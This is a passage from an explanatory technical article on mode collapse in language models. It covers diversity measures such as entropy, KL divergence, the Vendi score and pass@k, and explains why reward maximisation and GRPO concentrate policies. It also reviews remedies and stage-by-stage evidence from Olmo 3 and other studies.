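# Mode collapse in RLHF, reward-guided search, red-teaming, synthetic data and debate

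## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few kinds of answer when other good kinds exist. The pattern is easiest to see when someone puts the same open question to a model many times. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" to 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 138. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the counts overlap.)

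The test repeats one from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 25 models and described two clusters of answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 answers from that project, they found the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, as part of a long tail of rare comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is not a typical case.

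### Terms and tools

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling means drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities until the output is complete. This gives every complete output its own probability, so the model defines a distribution over outputs for each prompt, which researchers call a policy. Temperature reshapes the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the sampler always takes the most likely one. Any measurement of output variety therefore depends on the temperature used.

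Post-training follows pretraining on large amounts of text. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Then comes training on preferences between answers, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), and often reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is correct. The reference policy is the policy from which preference training or reinforcement learning starts. Developers train a reward model to score outputs as human raters would. A judge is any person or model that scores outputs or decides who won a debate.

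Five tools for aligning and overseeing AI rest on these parts:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a policy so that its outputs score higher with a reward model.
- Reward-guided search leaves the policy alone and uses a reward model to choose among many sampled outputs or partial outputs.
- Automated red-teaming uses one model to write prompts that provoke harmful or faulty behaviour in another, so that developers find the weaknesses first.
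- Synthetic data generation uses a model to write examples for training or testing models.
- Debate has two models argue opposing answers before a judge, in the hope that the exchange exposes errors the judge would have missed.

Each of them needs a policy that can produce more than one kind of output.

### Where the term comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier method for producing images. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) described a common failure in which the generator produces the same output whatever noise it receives. The paper attributed this to the discriminator processing each image separately, so that its feedback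 pulls every output towards whichever image currently looks most real and does nothing to push the outputs apart. The proposed remedy was to let the discriminator compare images within a batch.

Total collapse was rare even then. Goodfellow (2017) noted in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that collapse was usually partial, for example many pictures of the same dog from different angles. According to *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), mode collapse first appeared in language models after developers introduced SFT and RLHF. The title refers to Elias, a lighthouse keeper who recurs in model-written stories.

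### An exact definition

A mode, for a language model, is a distinct kind of output that holds a noticeable share of the probability. It might be a strategy for solving a problem, a stance on a contested question or a type of attack. To say that modes have been lost, one needs a way of counting them that takes account of how common each one is. Entropy provides it. If the modes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

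H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and exp(H) is the effective number of modes, meaning the number of equally likely modes that would give the same entropy. Take four answers with probability 0.25 each. H is ln 4, about 1.386, and the effective number is exactly 4. Now let training shift the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. H falls to about 0.168 and the effective number to about 1.18. All four answers are still possible, but anyone who samples the model a handful of times will probably see one.

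In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) use this quantity to define mode collapse. They group only the correct, validly reasoned solutions to a problem by strategy and compute the effective number of strategies. Collapse occurs when training substantially reduces this number and suppresses strategies that initially had non-negligible probability. For open questions, "acceptable" can replace "correct".

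Mode collapse is defined relative to a starting point, so the river metaphors show concentration but not necessarily collapse. To show collapse, they would have to be compared with what the same models produced before post-training, which the experiment did not sample, or with what people would write. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that favours it may reflect its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the results.

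The restriction to acceptable answers matters just as much. Suppose a model gives eight equally likely answers to a problem, four right and four wrong, and training eliminates the wrong ones. The effective number over all answers halves, from 8 to 4, while the effective number of right answers stays at 4. This is successful learning. Yu and colleagues write the general case as an identity. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

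total entropy = entropy of right versus wrong + p × entropy among right answers + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong answers

The total can fall because of any of the three terms. Similarly, a model that stops producing harmful outputs, such as instructions for a crime, has lost a mode that its developers wanted to remove.

Training software commonly logs token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step, averaged over the answer. It falls when strategies vanish, but also when errors vanish or when the model settles on one phrasing for each strategy. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with six variants of RLVR. One variant, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the effective number of correct strategies ended at 84% of its starting value in the smaller model and 86% in the larger. They ran each setting only once, so the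 exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, GTPO kept the fewest strategies of the six at both sizes, so near-zero token entropy is a good reason to count the strategies directly.

Model collapse differs from mode collapse in that it develops over generations of models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes it as the degradation that follows when developers repeatedly train a model on data from its own earlier versions. Definitions vary, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the same results can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Here the term means the loss of rare cases, and then of quality, over repeated rounds of such training. Mode collapse needs only one round of training and can leave the quality of each answer intact.

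### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

A model that always gives the same suitable answer to a given question has no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. A lack of variety across prompts is harder for a single user to notice. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using about 70,000 prompts that covered 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Any one poem may look fresh, but every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, an OLMo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model began with "Cold steel walls confine".

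Each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words somewhere in the collection, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. The figure for a set of published human poems was 12%, though that set held only 1,442 poems and published poets are a demanding comparison. The models can still produce rare rhymes but seldom do, which fits a definition of mode collapse based on probability better than one based on lost ability.

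### The measures and what each one misses

Entropy over modes is the most direct measure, but someone must first decide which answers belong to the same mode. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.23 modes for the time metaphors when they counted every comparison in every answer, but 1.86 when they kept only the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor. An effective number near 2 can come from two equally common modes or from one dominant mode and several rare ones. The single-metaphor answers had one dominant mode, the river, at 85.1%. It therefore helps to also report the share of the most common mode.

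Entropy describes one distribution. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and its value depends on their order. Let p be the even distribution over four answers and q the collapsed one (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Then KL(p ‖ q) is about 2.08 and KL(q ‖ p) about 1.22. The gap widens as q collapses further. If three of the answers have zero probability under q, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because those answers still have positive probability under p, while KL(q ‖ p) rises only to ln 4, about 1.39. If p is the reference policy and q the policy in training, KL(p ‖ q) is the forward divergence and KL(q ‖ p) the reverse. Neither measures variety directly, since a policy that moves from wrong answers to right ones may also end up far from the reference.

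Counting distinct n-grams takes the least computation of the measures. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number, often with a correction for length. The score measures variety in wording only, so it can rise while variety in meaning falls. For example, "Time is a river, and nobody swims upstream" and "Our years run like water to the sea" share no words but express the same idea. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports such a divergence in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish checkpoints from each training stage. On story-writing prompts, a length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the "Think" version, which was post-trained to reason before it answers, while a measure of difference in meaning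 fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Computer programs allow a cleaner test of content. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of model-written programs on the same inputs and counted two as equivalent if they returned the same results, even if their code looked different. They gave credit only to programs that ran without error, because otherwise random tokens would score highest.

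For ordinary text, the usual measure of difference in meaning is embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 for the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts, and embedding distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs. These scores can be hard to interpret because answers to the same prompt can score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those different-idea pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that the Hivemind analysis had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so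 some excess similarity remained even under this stricter comparison. Embeddings can also miss similarities in structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories still converge on certain emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity.

Another measure is based on whether answers contradict one another. A classifier estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that one entails the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the two probabilities, so 0 means mutual agreement and values above 1 mean net contradiction. This can detect opposite stances expressed in similar language, which embeddings may place close together. It cannot distinguish a range of reasonable views from inconsistency, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge about their own results on contested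 questions.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a metric of the same name that converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs without sorting them into modes. To compute it, one divides the n × n table of similarities between n outputs by n and takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues. The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and n when they are entirely dissimilar. Errors in the similarities carry over to the score. For example, four metaphors that express four different ideas score about 2.2 instead of 4 if each pair is assigned a similarity of 0.7.

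Pass@k, used where answers can be checked, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Two models that are each right half the time can therefore have very different pass@16 scores. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest averages 50%, while a model with an even chance on every problem scores above 99.99%. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, a method called DAPO raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy with one answer per problem from 36.0% to 77.2% on a mathematics benchmark, while pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 92.6%. That drop is small and comes from a single run, but the training clearly did not help the model solve more problems within 64 attempts. Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers, so a model that repeats one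 working solution scores as well as a model that finds ten.

### Why scoring one output at a time cannot reveal collapse

Reward models, accuracy checks and most judges score one output at a time, and developers then average the scores. If the first of the four answers in the earlier example scores 0.91 and the others score 0.90, the even policy averages 0.9025 and the collapsed policy averages 0.9097. The average rises slightly even though nearly all variety is lost, and if the four scores were equal, it would not change at all. Refining the individual scores cannot fix this, because they do not measure how outputs relate to one another. The GAN discriminator of 2016 had the same defect.

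*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. It cites a deployed system of AI agents, recorded by Pandey, whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while its output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The Olmo 3 stories are a starker example. When Karouzos and colleagues had a model judge compare them in pairs, it preferred the post-trained model's story to the base model's more than 97% of the time, yet the Vendi score across 16 samples per prompt had dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6.

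## Why maximising a score concentrates a policy

Training a policy to maximise a score for single outputs tends to reduce the variety of its outputs, and the score cannot measure that loss. The mechanism is the same whether the score comes from a reward model, a program that checks answers or a red-teaming setup that rewards only successful attacks. It is easiest to see when no penalty ties the policy to a reference policy.

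Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible answers, and answer i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ. Training maximises the expected reward,

J = Σ pᵢ rᵢ

Nothing in this sum depends on how spread out the probabilities are. If two answers have the same reward, moving probability from one to the other leaves J unchanged. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that in RLVR every policy that gives only correct answers reaches the maximum, whether it repeats one of them or divides its probability evenly among them. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the rest, the only optimum is to give that answer every time. Expected reward therefore never favours variety. When several answers tie for the highest reward, the path of training determines which of them the policy keeps giving.

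### The push on each answer

Give each answer an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ). Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ at the expense of all the other answers: pᵢ grows at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and every other pₖ shrinks at the rate pₖpᵢ. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σ pₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

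The bracket, called the advantage, is the amount by which an answer beats the policy's current average. Variety depends on the factor pᵢ in front of it. In training on samples, this factor takes effect through frequency, because the policy produces a common answer more often and that answer therefore receives more updates.

Take two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The expected reward J is 0.6.

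| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| B (correct) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| C (wrong) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

A and B are equally good, but A's push is five times as large. Following the equations forward in small steps shows B's probability rising to about 0.101 and then falling. B's share of the correct answers drops from 17% at the start to 10% when accuracy reaches 86%, 5.6% at 96% accuracy, and 2.9% at 99%.

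*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. It proves that under continuous gradient ascent, every behaviour with less than the top reward vanishes, and that among behaviours tied for the top reward, the ratio of a more common one to a less common one keeps growing.

They also built a small, deliberately artificial demonstration of why losing a behaviour can matter. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label-A questions alone made the model answer as Alice every time. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same underlying questions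 with label B fell from 40% to zero, a drop that the training score did not show.

### Sampling, small gaps and feedback

In practice, training uses a few samples to estimate how much to raise or lower each answer's probability. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update.

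With exact gradients, two equally good answers that start with equal probability would stay equally likely, but sampling makes their probabilities diverge. Lochab and colleagues showed this in a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs started with equal probability, GRPO collapsed onto one of them in all five runs. It collapsed onto the first output in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. When one correct output started with even a slightly higher probability than the other two, GRPO collapsed onto that output every time.

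A rare answer can also miss an update altogether. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group of N answers changes the policy without containing a particular correct answer. If the policy is right with probability μ and gives the rare correct answer with probability τ, that chance is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

For answer B in the example, μ is 0.6 and τ is 0.1. The chance is 0.40 with groups of two, 0.57 with groups of four, 0.43 with groups of eight and 0.03 with groups of 32. Very small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, and then nothing changes. Large groups usually include B. Intermediate groups, which developers often use to save computation, are the worst for B. A simulation by Plyusov and colleagues with 10,000 correct actions out of 128,000 showed the same pattern. The total probability of being correct rose at every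 group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct actions became less likely. Which group sizes are worst depends on the starting probabilities, so the simulation does not identify a size to avoid in a real language model.

GRPO can also amplify small differences in reward. Suppose that four answers in a group of eight score 0.91 with a reward model and the other four score 0.90. The average is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO assigns advantages of about +1 and −1, even though the gap of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model. It would assign the same advantages if four answers were right and four were wrong.

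Finally, each update changes what the policy samples next. Once B's probability has dropped to 0.001, only about one in 125 groups of eight samples contains it. In the other 124, nothing reinforces B, and any probability A gains comes partly from B.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that a policy trained with GRPO, or with the related methods DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability come to use one strategy for nearly all its answers to a prompt. They make assumptions about the learning rate and answer length, and define a strategy as a set of answers that training updates make more or less likely together. When they trained Qwen and Phi models, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly, which they attribute to the loss of strategies. A warning index based on the similarity of updates within a group rose before the drop, which fits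 their explanation but does not establish the cause.

Other runs ended far from a single strategy: all six RLVR variants that Yu and colleagues tested kept most of their correct strategies.

### How much belongs to the objective

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same gradient and conclude that collapse is inevitable as long as expected reward is the objective. They call it "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm". For answers with unequal rewards this is largely right, because the objective itself has its only optimum at the best answer, and any optimiser that succeeds will end up there. (An entropy bonus is an exception, since it changes the objective.)

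For equally good answers the claim is too strong, because the objective allows some of them to disappear but the ordinary gradient causes it. The natural gradient, a different optimiser, rescales each step by its effect on the probabilities. This removes the factor pᵢ, so the pushes in the example become 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6, and A and B keep their ratio of five to one while C disappears. According to the paper's abstract, the log-ratio of two probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward. That is true of the natural gradient, but the paper's theorem is about the ordinary gradient, under which the log-ratio changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where a is the advantage.

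Sampling noise can also concentrate a policy, even when the average update is zero. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. They used a basic policy gradient that gave a reward of 1 for a valid path and did not subtract an average. Once every sampled path is valid, the average update is zero, but each update still reinforces whichever path was sampled. They prove that the policy's expected distance from an even spread over valid steps never shrinks at this stage. In the experiment, the number of distinct paths kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, until the model gave only one path for each pair of endpoints. GRPO would have stopped learning once accuracy reached 100%, because all rewards in a group would have been equal.

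In the same task, Q-learning preserved several paths. It estimates the future reward of each possible next step, and all valid steps end up with the same estimate. However, it needed rewards for individual steps. With a reward only for the finished path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The comparison shows that the choice of algorithm matters, but Q-learning also had more information.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

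Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor pᵢ by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, a method they call inverse probability scaling. An outcome here is whatever the reward depends on, such as a final answer, and many different texts may lead to it. If training treats the divisor as a fixed number, the push on each logit becomes

pᵢ(rᵢ/pᵢ − Σ rₖ) = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

In the example the rewards sum to 2, so the pushes are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and −0.8 for C. The pushes reach zero when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ, so each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. B catches up with A, and both end with probability 1/2, while C ends with 0.

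If a policy samples answers in proportion to their reward, many mediocre answers can together outweigh a good one. For example, when one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the hundred together receive 91% of the probability. Adding the same constant to every reward also changes the probabilities, though it doesn't affect ordinary reward maximisation. This is awkward for reward models trained on comparisons, because their zero point is arbitrary.

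The experiments mostly favour inverse scaling. Sinha and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. Training with inverse scaling instead of ordinary GRPO raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for block structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logical expressions. In a search for drug-like molecules with 10,000 evaluations, inverse scaling found 7,371 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, against 5,695 for REINVENT, a standard method. On a grid with several equally good regions, it came much closer to the reward-proportional target in two dimensions, but only modestly closer in four.

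Another test had two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO almost always finished at the endpoint with more routes. With inverse scaling, the policy still reached both endpoints but narrowed to a few routes to each. Inverse scaling preserves variety only between outcomes that someone has defined as distinct.

In practice nobody knows pᵢ, so the method estimates it from how often an outcome appears in the group. Tiny estimates produce huge rewards, so the method sets a minimum on the estimate to keep training stable. The best result on the causal graphs came from groups of 16 with a minimum of 0.2. At that setting, outcomes that appear once and three times have the same weight, so the method mostly penalises very frequent outcomes. With groups of 32 and the same minimum, the result dropped from 43.9% to 25.6%, so the method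 is sensitive to these settings.

The estimate fails altogether when outcomes hardly ever repeat. Every outcome then appears once in a group of G and has an estimated probability of 1/G, so all rewards are divided by the same number, which GRPO's normalisation cancels out. In *MIPS*, Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026) confirmed the problem on grids of up to 512 by 512 cells. The policy drifted away from its target as the grid grew, and larger groups only delayed this. Their alternative trains a second model to estimate how likely a route is among all routes to the same outcome. Dividing the route's probability by this estimate gives the outcome's probability without needing repeats. With this method, the policy stayed near the target over a much wider range of grid sizes. They tested it on grids, molecules and evolutionary trees, but not on text.

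Inverse scaling is also vulnerable to noisy rewards, because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the reward. If a checker mistakenly accepts one rare wrong answer, inverse scaling will make that answer as common as each correct one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more variety can preserve bad outputs when the reward does not penalise them enough.

### Collapse as overtraining

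In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), sampling eight answers per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy with one attempt on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training spent on problems with seven or eight correct answers out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

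The argument starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵, so more training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256. One success in eight attempts may be luck, but a Bayesian estimate that allows for this still assigns 97% of the potential benefit to problems with no successes.

When they restricted updates to those problems, pass@256 rose above that of the untrained model on both benchmarks. Such updates only lower the probability of wrong answers, and some of that probability moves to right answers that were never sampled. Even in ordinary training, some problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. This counts against Lochab and colleagues' claim that a correct answer cannot recover once it is too rare to be sampled. Their toy policy gives each output its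 own logit, but in a language model an update on one problem also affects the others.

Stopping training early also helped. With a training method that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the untrained model's 80.9%. But it also lowered accuracy with one attempt from 38.9% to 36.0%.

The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues treat sharpening as a property of every update. Overtraining alone does not explain why extra practice on a solved problem should narrow the policy, but the feedback loop does. The worked example has the same pattern. B lost 40% of its share of the correct answers as accuracy rose from 60% to 86%, and nearly half of what remained as accuracy rose from 96% to 99%.

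The two groups disagree about the remedy. Sinha and colleagues hold that collapse will return unless the objective changes. Chen and colleagues kept correctness as the only reward and changed which problems received updates, and for how long. Their results suggest that serious collapse is not inevitable within a normal training run, at least for one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set. But they measured pass@k, which does not count distinct solutions, so early stopping may preserve less variety than it appears. Neither group compared inverse scaling with early stopping by counting distinct correct strategies on the same problems.

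## Where language models lose variety in post-training

People often blame RLHF for mode collapse, partly because of an early misunderstanding. In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, Janus, reported in the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave far less varied answers than davinci, a base model (one that has had only pretraining). When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus suspected RLHF, but OpenAI had revealed little about the training. It later emerged that the model had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, without RLHF.

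*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across a few more prompts, none of the base, supervised and RLHF models had consistently higher entropy than the others.

This small test measured only the entropy of the next token. A commenter on the post objected that such a measure could miss collapse over a whole text, and cited an OpenAI policy, overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment, whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Many different sentences can lead to a wedding, so each token may be hard to predict even when the ending never changes. The commenter had also found it much harder to get different kinds of poetry from text-davinci-003 than from text-davinci-002.

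*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared supervised and RLHF models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that the comparison found RLHF made summaries less varied, both within a prompt and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

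### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues used the published Olmo 3 checkpoints to follow the loss through training. They drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Where a model reasoned before answering, they scored only the final answer. Three lines of models start from the same base model:

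- **Think** learned in SFT from about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- **Instruct** learned in SFT from about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources, including three GPT models. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its six versions had reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with different rewards.

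The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods and ended with similar variety, but they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think learned from two related teacher models that produce a narrow range of answers, so it had little variety left to lose by the time it reached DPO. Results on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. DPO lowered Instruct's variety by 53 points on one set of news summaries but raised it by 21 on grade-school mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning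 then lowered it by 37.

The comparison has several confounds. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Think had already lost 62 points by then, and Instruct's SFT restored 24 of them, so its data did not cause the remaining 38-point loss. The two SFT datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers, and all the models belong to one family and are the same size. The reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards, so DPO was the only stage trained on preferences, and the study doesn't test RLHF with a reward model.

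RL-Zero's 93% partly reflects how little these models changed. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a model judge rated most versions' stories about as good as the base model's. In one version trained longer on code, accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and embedding distance on that task rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Among correct programs alone, however, the distance fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

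Karouzos and colleagues also suppressed Think's reasoning at sampling time to test whether reasoning first was responsible for the lost variety. They report that variety did not recover, which their scores support for mathematics but not for summaries. The embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles. The news summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore be due to poor summarising.

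### How much of the loss was error

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all answers and then among only the correct ones, to separate the removal of errors from real narrowing. Any loss that remains among correct answers is real narrowing. They report that it made up 83% of the loss on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. They report 38% for MBPP, another programming benchmark, but their table of scores implies 62% to 65% for the finished Think and Instruct models.

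The HumanEval figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the models' correct programs on different sets of problems. The base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its correct programs come from a small and probably easy set. Think and Instruct solved more than 95%. The narrowing on any given problem could therefore be larger or smaller than the figure.

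Variety among correct answers can make it more useful to sample several answers and take the most common. An RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

Contested questions have no answer key, so no such split is possible. Think lost 78% of its embedding distance on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The scores don't show whether any views disappeared, or which ones.

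### Supervised training copies the spread of its data

A base model is a questionable standard for variety, since some of its answers are bad. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The ratio R is the model's collision probability, C, divided by the human one. If people split evenly between two answers, their C is 0.5. A model that gives those answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a C of 0.82, so R is 1.64. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied, or over-dispersed, if R is below 1.

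On three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a demographic group, three of four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started near the human level. On programming problems, measured by similarity in code structure, the two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied, with medians from 0.74 to 1.64. Faulty programs may account for some of the excess variety, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the model programs only had to parse as Python.

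Further supervised training on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than roughly 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1. Small amounts of data could make the match worse. For the model that began near the human level, the ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

The direction of the error follows from an identity. Let p be the human distribution, and let b be the average error in the model's probabilities over repeated training runs. Then

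average R = 1 + (variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / C(p)

The variance and the squared error can only make the model's answers more alike. The last term can have either sign, and it is negative when the model gives too little probability to answers common among people. For example, if people choose two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and every run learns 0.5 and 0.5, the squared error adds 0.32 and the last term subtracts 0.64, so R is about 0.61.

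Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where q is the model's distribution. A model that fits its data closely enough must therefore have roughly the right amount of variety. But a model can also have the right amount of variety while fitting the data poorly. If it swaps the probabilities of a majority and a minority answer, its collision probability still equals the human one, but it gives the minority answer more often than the majority answer.

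Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that more supervised training made models less varied, which looks like the opposite result. The difference comes from the data, because a model that fits its data well will reproduce the data's range, whether wide or narrow. The surveys contained many people's answers to each question, whereas ordinary instruction data covers a narrower range than pretraining text does.

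Springer and colleagues had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and genre. Larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but with ordinary prompting, larger instruction-tuned models produced less varied stories than smaller ones, perhaps because they fit the narrow data used to tune them more closely.

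Their remedy separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it:

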